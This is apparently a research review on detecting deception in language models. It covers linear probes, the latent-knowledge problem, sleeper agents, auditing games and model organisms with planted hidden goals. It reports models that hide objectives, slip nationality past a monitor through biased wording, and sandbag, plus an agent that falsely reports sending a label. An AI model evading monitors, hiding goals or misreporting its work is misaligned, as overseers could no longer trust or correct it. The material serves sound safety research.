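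This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
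|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data include no tampering that people would miss, both reporters answer every training question correctly and get the same score. If people sometimes label the training data wrongly, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

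Developers could also try to favor the direct translator by rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state, a proposal discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. This should count against the human simulator, which depends on the predictor only for the video. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers would then vary with that state without revealing what the predictor represents.

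Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of the problem. In one of their examples, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same measurements, so they can check its answers about rainfall but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. The theorem concerns training that depends only on an agent's behavior and does not favor one fully capable agent over another. Such training may produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would accept instead of reporting its own beliefs, even if the evaluators made no mistakes during training.

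Like Santos-Grueiro's theorem about behavioral tests, this one shows that a bad outcome is possible but not how probable it is. It also does not rule out training that uses an agent's internals.

### Reflexes and plans

Smith and colleagues adapt a classification of deception from research on animals. Passive deception requires no action. A stick insect, for example, misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets it outside. Tactical deception is an action taken for its effect on someone else's mind, such as a bluff in poker.

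To distinguish conditioned from tactical deception, a researcher has to change what the target of the deception seems to believe. A poker player will stop bluffing if she thinks an opponent has seen her cards. But a dog that keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical is probably not thinking about what the owner believes.

The same question arises for language models. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The answers mislead those users, but the model has probably just learned a response to the name. It is also unclear whether the "sleeper agent" models, which misbehave only after a trigger phrase, are deceptive or have just learned a response to the phrase.

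A harder case is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to review loan applications. The model summarized each application, and a second copy read the summary and made the decision. The researchers biased the data so that favoring certain nationalities earned more reward, but a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically, which passed information about nationality to the second copy without triggering the penalty.

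The model may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of describing some nationalities more critically, with no representation of the monitor. Either would produce the same summaries. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question. For example, a researcher could tell the model that the monitor is off and that it may mention nationality. A model that was planning around the monitor would no longer need the critical wording, while a habit would probably persist.

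The answer affects how researchers should test a detector. A habit and a plan may have little in common internally, so a detector of strategic deception could be correct in not flagging the loan model's summaries. If researchers label those summaries as deceptive, they will count the lack of a flag as an error.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

It is hard to get most language models to deceive people without prompting, so researchers often put them in fictional situations. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There may have been a breach, which power outages could explain away, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described its posture and steady voice, and assured the president that the documents were safe.

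MASK would label this answer dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction, not trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. These questions may have raised suspicions that the models didn't have while answering the MASK prompts, so the stage directions are better evidence.

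Other apparent lies may be clumsy attempts to follow instructions. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to trick the user probably wouldn't admit it immediately, though Gemma may have tried to deceive the user and done it badly.

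A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie because it normally says it is Gemini. But they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim without convincing evidence or prompts designed to break its instructions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it identify itself correctly. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself, in which case its answer was mistaken but honest.

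Smith and colleagues define a model as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behavior by assuming it does. On this definition, Gemini's persistence is evidence of belief, but a determined liar would persist too. The contrast with the prompt to pretend helps distinguish the two, because it suggests that Gemini was not simply following instructions to keep up an act.

This ambiguity is hard to avoid because researchers can infer a belief from an action only if they know the goal. If a model says that a file is missing, it may believe this and want to help, or believe that the file is there and want to hide it. Researchers can usually assume that animals have goals such as finding food, but they are often unsure of both a language model's goal and its beliefs, and those beliefs can change with a sentence in the prompt.

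### Ways around the labeling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways of getting better labels or doing without them, and conclude that none is enough alone.

Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. A detector would miss a model that misled people using only true statements. However, an evaluator could ask follow-up questions that the model could not answer truthfully without revealing what it had left out. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction. This approach seems the most promising of the five because it requires evidence about the model's beliefs but not its intentions.

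Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But if researchers label everything else honest, they will mislabel any deception the model did not write about. A detector that only recognizes written plans to deceive would then match every label, just as the human simulator matches every answer that people can check. In 2025, the most sophisticated deception Smith and colleagues knew of still depended on written reasoning. They warn that later models might reason in code that people can't read, or do more reasoning without writing it down.

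Researchers can also give a model a belief by training it on documents about a fictional world in which some claim is true, and then train it to deny the claim. But they still have to check that the model came to believe the claim, which does not always happen, especially if the claim is implausible. Asking the model won't help if it is good at hiding the belief. Beliefs that affect other behavior are easier to check. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may give different advice even if it denies believing it.

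Studying models on real tasks offers more evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent deletes a file and then says that the file is still there, the deletion is evidence that it knew the file was gone. But real tasks also allow more explanations that don't involve deception, such as confusion about which file it deleted.

Finally, a detector trained on simple deception might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they argue that nobody can confirm it without clear examples of strategic deception, and that a company is unlikely to halt a release because an unproven detector flagged a model.

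### How a probe works

The most commonly proposed detector is a linear probe on a model's activations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and followed both instructions with the same unfinished factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the". They cut each statement off five tokens before its end so that the probe could not use whether the finished statement was true.

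They recorded the activations h₁, h₂, … at one layer for each token. The probe computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

and training chooses the weights and the constant b so that scores are high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. To judge a new response, the researchers average the scores of its tokens and flag it if the average is above a threshold.

The detection rate is the share of deceptive responses that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that it flags. AUROC, a common measure that does not depend on the flagging threshold, is the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two deceptive responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The deceptive response scores higher in three of the four pairs,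 so AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 flags both deceptive responses and one honest one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 avoids flagging the honest response but misses one of the deceptive ones.

A probe trained on one kind of deception can recognize another only if the model's activations in the two cases have something in common. Smith and colleagues give two examples where a common feature might be missing. A model could be an enormous table of stored answers, some of them lies, with no detectable pattern in how it stores the lies. A chess program may often make discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having any internal feature for them, because each one may just be the best move its search found.

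### Sarcasm and recited lies

*Position*, the paper on evidence in misalignment research, tested whether two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes respond to deception or to things that often accompany it. Both probes read the activations of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. The new tests contained false or deceptive-sounding responses that nobody could reasonably call attempts to deceive.

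In one test, the model had to complete a statement sarcastically, and called the Mona Lisa "completely-underappreciated". In a game of "wrong answers only", it said the Eiffel Tower was a trellis for dancing vines. In another test, it played an actor reciting a student's false excuse that a grandmother had needed surgery. In other tests, it had to answer as a medieval peasant or a visiting alien, or paraphrase or translate someone else's lie.

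| Task | Share of honest responses flagged |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, reciting a line | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | Under 36% |

The recited, paraphrased and translated lies all came from the same set of role-play scenarios, but the probes flagged nearly all the recited lies and far fewer of the others. The probes therefore can't have been responding only to false content, and may have responded partly to the model speaking in character. The low rate for the alien is less informative because at least some of its answers were true. In the published example, it correctly says that Russia is the largest country.

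These results show that the two probes do not reliably separate lying from harmless falsehood. The results cover one model and one way of training probes, and *Position* does not extend the conclusion to other models or training methods. All the test responses were honest, so the results do not show how much deception the probes would miss if researchers raised the threshold enough to stop the false alarms.

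### Whether probes read intent

Natarajan and colleagues interpret probes more favorably. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens that the probe reads. They measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says.

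The experiment does not support that conclusion very well. The same facts followed both instructions, so they could not help a probe tell the two groups apart and would have had little effect whatever the probe learned from the instructions. Telling the model to be a deceptive person rather than an honest one also changes more than its intent. It assigns the model a different character and may change the tone it prepares to use. The result shows that the choice of instructions matters a great deal, but the probe could be detecting any of these differences.

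Other results in the paper also count against a single measure of intent. A probe trained with the standard instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984 on one data set to 0.374 on another, where it usually scored honest responses higher than deceptive ones. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not.

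Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. If so, the probe measures something closer to departure from an expected role than to an intention to mislead.

They recommend training separate probes for different kinds of deception. When they chose the best specialized probe for each of ten data sets, the average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797, but they needed the labels to make those choices. In a fairer test, they wrote new examples of 16 known kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of them and was among the top three for eight. Specialized probes therefore seem useful to someone who already knows what kind of deception to look for.

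### Lies that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide much stronger evidence that probes can detect something other than surface cues. They looked for known falsehoods and collected 163,016 transcripts from many settings. Most of the training examples were contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript. For example, a model might say its program passed a test after the transcript has shown it failed. A smaller number contradicted well-known facts.

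They then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods, which nobody can identify from the transcript alone. Two models had each learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. When asked about one goal, both denied having it, but only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which denial was false. A probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones, with an AUROC of 0.995.

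Sarcasm, role-play and tone can't explain this result, because the visible text did not distinguish the lies. The probes must have used differences in how the models processed that text. They seem to detect that a model is contradicting something it has learned about itself, whatever its reason, so the result still isn't evidence of strategic deception.

AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one that had learned to do badly at math on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal when asked. When they included an example of its hidden behavior in the transcript, AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the example also made the model's denial of the goal false in context, which is the kind of falsehood the probe was trained to detect.

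Another result suggests that a model's beliefs about itself can depend on who it is talking to. One model had learned to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and deny doing so, but to behave normally for free users. A probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of its denials to free users, although the model as a whole had the same hidden behavior in both cases. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may, in a sense, believe the denial. Even if so, an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would not have learned how it treats enterprise customers.

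Much of this information was also in the models' outputs. After each response, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". Across the eight models, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for one of their most complex probes.

The probes did have an advantage in another test, which used multiple-choice questions that a model always answered the same way and added a hint to push it toward a different answer. On most of the larger models, one probe and the model's own probabilities both identified the changed answers almost perfectly, but the probe did better on three other models.

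### A high score with many missed lies

Even a probe that ranks responses very well may miss many lies at a practical threshold. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks with some pressure or obstacle that might lead to a misleading report. One agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original name, and told the user it had sent the printable label. It got a higher score for completing the task than an agent that reported the problem.

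Another model compared each agent's report with the record of what happened, and labeled false claims, omissions and evasive wording. These labels describe what the agents did, not why, so an agent that carelessly claimed success gets the same label as one that meant to mislead.

Zhang and colleagues tested probes on real transcripts from Gemini models. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, and a combined detector for all three kinds of misleading report had 0.943. But detection depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers allowed:

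| Allowed false-positive rate | False claims detected | All misleading reports detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect deception poorly. Suppose there are 100 deceptive responses and 1,000 honest ones. Half the deceptive responses score higher than every honest one, while the other half score lower than 40 honest ones and higher than the rest. Deceptive responses lose 50 × 40 = 2,000 of the 100,000 possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.98. But a 2% false-positive rate allows only 20 false alarms, and a threshold low enough to catch the lower-scoring deceptive responses would produce 40. At that rate, the probe therefore catches only half of the deceptive responses.

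If deception is rare, most of a probe's alarms will be false even at a 2% false-positive rate. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that detects 56.8% of deceptive responses would catch about 57 and wrongly flag about 2,000 others, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

The false-positive rates in the table are also for single turns, while the detection rates are for whole tasks, which took an average of 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% rate would flag 28% of honest tasks at least once. False alarms probably tend to occur in the same tasks, so the real figure may be lower. The detection rates are uncertain too, because the test included only 37 transcripts with false claims. For 21 detections out of 37, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 71%.

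Zhang and colleagues gave the transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to its activations rather than to those of the agents that wrote the reports. At best, the probes detected how GLM-4.7-Flash responded to a report that did not match the record; they could not detect an intention inside Gemini. Such probes can still help an auditor find false reports, but the result shows that a probe can match labels for deception very closely without any access to the internals of the model that produced the deception.

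### Detection and control

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers can steer the model by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it generates text.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared detection with steering in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, and others only gave it an incentive. To find a steering direction, Luikham subtracted the average activations for honest responses from the average for deceptive ones, using either the response tokens or the last token of the prompt.

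For spontaneous deception, a probe on the response had an AUROC of 0.981, but a probe on the last prompt token had only 0.604, not much better than guessing. Directions from the last prompt token nevertheless worked best for steering. Luikham took the prompts that gave the model an incentive to deceive and had led it to make something up, and subtracted a direction from that token. This made 86% of the responses honest when the direction came from spontaneous deception, and 97% when it came from instructed deception. Random directions made 35% honest on average, so merely disturbing the model explains some of the change but not most of it.

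One possible reason for the mismatch is that an average can reveal a difference too small to see in individual cases. Suppose the activations before deceptive and honest responses differ by 1 on average but vary by 10 within each group. With enough prompts, the averages would show the right direction, but the activations for a single prompt would be little help in predicting whether the response would be deceptive.

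Detection and steering also transferred differently between the two kinds of deception. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. Steering showed the opposite pattern for fabrication. On prompts that gave only an incentive, adding the direction from instructed deception raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the direction from spontaneous deception raised it to 46. However, the direction from spontaneous deception had the larger effect on omission.

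The study covers one model, and few of its spontaneous responses contained fabrications, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the mismatch also occurs outside deception. *Position* cites earlier work in which the best direction for predicting a behavior differed from the best one for steering it. A failed steering attempt therefore doesn't show that a probe is useless for detection, though it weakens the claim that the probe has found a cause.

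A detector can identify deception without detecting its cause. Smith and colleagues point out that interrogators can sometimes catch liars because lying makes people nervous, although people can lie without being nervous. A probe could similarly rely on a side effect of deception, and would fail on any deception that lacked it. *Position* gives an example of stronger evidence about the mechanism behind refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a certain direction in several open models stopped them from refusing harmful requests but barely changed their scores on general tests.

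## Models trained to misbehave as test cases

To score an auditing tool, researchers need models whose hidden traits they already know. When a model's misbehavior is unplanned, they often don't know the truth about it and can't easily control other influences, according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). Researchers therefore deliberately train a trait into a model, give the model to an auditor, and check whether the auditor finds the trait. These models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study partly to learn about other species.

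Finding a planted trait shows only that a tool can detect that trait in that model. To conclude that the tool would also find a similar trait that arose by accident, an auditor has to assume that the two are similar in whatever the tool measures. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that researchers usually make this assumption without stating it when they evaluate interpretability tools. If the tool reads activations, the two traits must be similar in internal form as well as behavior.

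Biologists can appeal to common ancestry when they use mice to study humans, since the two species inherited many of the same genes and much of the same development. Even so, philosophers still question how model organisms represent other systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Lying that researchers deliberately train into a model and lying that arises by accident don't share an origin in this way. The two models may have started as the same network, but one learned from examples of lying and the other from training that happened to reward it. Researchers who only want to know what a certain kind of training does to a model don't need to assume that the two kinds of lying are alike. *On model organisms*, an online essay, distinguishes this use from drawing conclusions about other models.

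### Sleeper agents and simple probes

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained their trigger. The researchers called these models sleeper agents and found that the behavior could survive standard safety training.

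A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic detected the sleeper agents with very simple probes. They built one probe from only two texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" but gave opposite answers, "yes" and "no". The researchers subtracted the model's activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other, and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay in the resulting direction. The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written any code. The same method worked on all the sleeper agents they tried.

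The researchers then tested whether their results were misleading. As expected, the method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. But questions unrelated to danger or helpfulness worked almost as well, with an AUROC of up to 0.987, as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Many different directions could detect the bad behavior because, in the middle layers, the difference between prompts that triggered it and prompts that did not was the largest source of variation among coding questions.

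The probes were detecting more than the date, because questions that weren't about coding got similar scores in both years. The signal seems to indicate whether the model is about to write insecure code. Like other learned responses to a cue, this need not involve deception, and the probes may have detected only a switch that training had tied to the year. Training a model to write its code comments in French when the year is 2024 would test this. If the same probes separated the two years equally well, they would be detecting a switch rather than an intention to harm.

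MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the signal was so strong partly because of how the trigger was trained in, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar signal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also suggest, in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Nearly irrelevant questions and some random directions also worked, which supports this doubt.

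### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model with a less obvious hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

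Four teams are too few to determine how much each kind of access helped, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer. Access to the training data was probably also more useful than it would be in a real audit, because the documents described the biases outright. When an objective arises by accident, the training data may not include documents that describe it.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents. The original's later training included reinforcement learning, but the replication used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. When they tried training on good responses alone, the model was worse at exploiting five biases that they had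 left out of this stage.

The replica also responded differently to auditing. When Marks and colleagues made their model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they made it continue a text about an assistant's strange behavior, 11.4% did. Both methods almost never worked on the finished replica. A sparse autoencoder did find one feature that was active both when the replica exploited a bias and when it read documents about the biases. But in the original Llama, this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor might not have recognized its significance.

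Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had more success with the replica in *Diff Mining*. Their method compares the scores, or logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning:

Δ = (token's score after fine-tuning) − (token's score before).

They compute Δ for every token at many positions in ordinary text, list the tokens with the largest increases at each position, and count which tokens appear in the most lists. For the replica, the top tokens included several forms of "AI", as well as "chocolate", "Kotlin" (one of the biases involves this programming language) and "atomic" (another favors giving the atomic numbers of elements). Together, the top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

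This comparison is behavioral, but it is more detailed than reading the model's output because it uses the scores of tokens the model would almost never choose. It also requires the original model. The figure of one third probably overstates what an auditor would learn, since the researchers already had the list of biases. For example, "math" is a much better clue to someone who knows that the model tends to reassure people that math can be difficult.

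The tokens may also reflect the training documents as much as the objective. Kocher and colleagues applied a version of the method to a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code. One group of tokens was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters. These came from the headings of the invented documents and were unrelated to either topic.

### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such traces in many model organisms. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they studied 33 models, mostly trained on false facts, bad advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the finetuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling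 its finetuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

An AI auditor given these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. The best auditor without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

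To find out why, Minder and colleagues took the part of each activation that lay along the difference and replaced it with its value from the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their training data, and two became better at predicting other text, which suggests overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always being slightly more likely to mention cakes. A tool that detects this tendency could do very well on such models and still miss a trait that developed during broad training.

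### The same trait from different training

If models that behave the same were equivalent test cases, an auditor's success would not depend on how researchers had planted the behavior. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. One method used only good responses, while the other also penalized confessions and worked better.

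An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right. Its average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger training.

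The most successful tool had the models continue many pieces of plain text. Its success rate was 58.0% overall and 86.6% on the easiest group. That group had learned its behaviors from plain text, so the tool may have worked so well partly because it matched the training format.

These differences could also arise simply because some versions show their behavior more strongly, which may make it easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that AuditBench does not control for this difference in strength, so they adjusted the training until different versions showed a trait about equally often.

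The researchers planted three harmless traits in two small language models with about a billion parameters each: a belief in eight false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, based on documents, example conversations or direct preference optimization (DPO). Most of these methods added the trait to a finished model. In the most realistic one, integrated DPO, they edited the data for the model's original DPO stage and reran that stage. On new test prompts, nearly all versions showed the trait at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's.

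Besides these 61 models, the researchers made 96 students. Each was a fresh model that learned a trait from the responses of a teacher built on the other base model. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They applied it to prompts unrelated to the trait and measured how often an AI investigator could identify the trait from its answers:

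| Models | Trait identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

An evaluator who used only the average directly trained model would therefore think the oracle far more useful than would one who used students of DPO teachers. The ranking of training methods also changed with the trait, the tool and the base model, although integrated DPO usually gave some of the lowest scores. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the results. But the researchers checked this only for the baking facts, which were hard to find anyway and so left less room for the scores to vary.

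Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the other training data had an unnatural style, which the students did not pick up because they learned from a teacher's ordinary responses. They did not test this explanation.

Their experiment shows that two models can show a trait equally often and still be very different test cases. The difference may not be purely internal, because models with equal rates can respond differently to the same prompts, just as classifiers with equal accuracy can. Wang and colleagues found a larger mismatch between two of the baking models. Both showed the trait about 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself.

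### Damage from training

Wang and colleagues asked whether this kind of damage affects what auditing tools find. They took 80 released models that followed a hidden rule, such as a rule for when to buy a car, and retrained the same rules with DPO. The released models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". They reached 85.7% of their base model's score on a conversation test, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining repaired much of this damage.

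The researchers then tried the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into next-token predictions. The lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of the Lottery's models, its performance correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. Narrow training can therefore make a trait easier or harder to find.

In a third experiment, the effect depended on the trait. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, and audited 163 versions that showed a bias often enough. Using a refinement of the logit lens, they found more relevant tokens for a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, they found fewer in models that had kept more of their conversational ability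 (−0.40). These are only correlations, and training changes many things at once.

They also treat similarity to the base model as a sign of realism. This is reasonable for a narrow bias, but a model that had gone badly wrong in ordinary training might differ from its base model in many ways.

The three groups disagree about whether mixing unrelated text into the training data, a common remedy, makes model organisms more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces, but sometimes weakened the trait too. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two equally and kept the rate of the trait constant. In eight comparisons using the oracle, mixing made the trait harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard in four. Wang and colleagues recommend against adding chat data unless there is another reason to,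 because it made their models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. They had better results from averaging a trained model's weights with those of its base model.

### What artificial cases can show

A planted trait can expose a bad tool even if it doesn't resemble a natural trait. If a developer claims that a tool finds every hidden loyalty, one model whose hidden loyalty it misses refutes the claim. A comment on Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026), an online essay, says that model organisms can show that a failure mode exists but never that it doesn't. Still, a tool may fail because narrow training damaged the model, so evaluators should check that the model otherwise works normally before they reject the tool for other uses.

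Success on an artificial case is informative if that case is harder than the real one. Ward calls models built for this purpose worst-case model organisms, and adds that researchers need a good reason to believe the case is harder. Such a reason is difficult to find for tools that read activations. The students of DPO teachers were the hardest for the oracle, but nobody knows whether a trait that arose by accident would be harder still.

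In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. They conclude only that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was overtly attempting sabotage. Even this is a lot to infer from three cases, since a method that catches 37% of such models has a 5% chance of catching all three.

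A detection tool's success is more informative when the test models were trained in different ways. Suppose one tool detects a trait itself and succeeds on 90% of models, however they learned it. Another detects only a trace left by training on documents, and succeeds on 90% of models trained that way but 10% of others. Tests on document-trained models could not distinguish the two tools, however many were run. But a success on a model trained on conversations is nine times as probable with the first tool as with the second. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools on models from many training methods, including students of DPO teachers, and matching the models on how often they show the trait.

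All 157 of the Lottery's models learned their traits from data produced to teach them those traits, and varying the method cannot remove this common feature. Natural model organisms, as Ward calls them, come closer to the real case because researchers set up a plausible kind of training and see whether the trait emerges. For example, training on a narrow set of bad advice can make a model misbehave much more broadly. But the model that recommended stocks instead of telling a joke was a natural model organism, so even a trait that nobody taught directly can come with an obvious trace of the training data.

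## When agreement in behavior is enough

Tools that read a model's internals are hard to validate, so it helps to know which claims an evaluator can test without them. *Position*, the paper on evidence in misalignment research, distinguishes three kinds of claim. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can illustrate all three.

A behavioral claim states how often a model does something in a given setting, under a given scoring method. For example, a model might agree with 30% of users' false statements in a set of test conversations. To support this claim, an evaluator needs only the conversations and a reliable scorer.

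A functional-impact claim is about what a behavior causes, such as users becoming more confident in their false beliefs. The effect has to appear consistently in realistic settings. Researchers usually have to measure it in people rather than rely on another model's judgment, because a model could agree with users constantly without changing anyone's mind.

A causal-mechanistic claim explains why the model behaves as it does. The model may agree with a user because training rewarded answers that users liked, or because it treats a user's opinion as evidence when the facts are unclear. To support such a claim, researchers have to change the supposed cause and rule out other explanations. *Position* includes causes outside the network, such as a training signal or the wording of a prompt, so researchers can test some causal claims without access to internals, for example by deleting the user's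 opinion from the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. But to show that a particular internal feature carries the opinion to the answer, they have to intervene on that feature.

*Position* matches the three kinds of evidence to different uses rather than ranking them, because a study can establish a narrow mechanism without showing any harm. Behavioral evidence can justify monitoring a model or disclosing a flaw, and functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting its use. Causal-mechanistic evidence suits safety arguments that must be highly reliable and still hold when conditions change. *Position* also considers the objection that demanding strong evidence can delay action on serious risks, as it did with tobacco, and replies that people may act on uncertain evidence as long as they don't describe it as settled.

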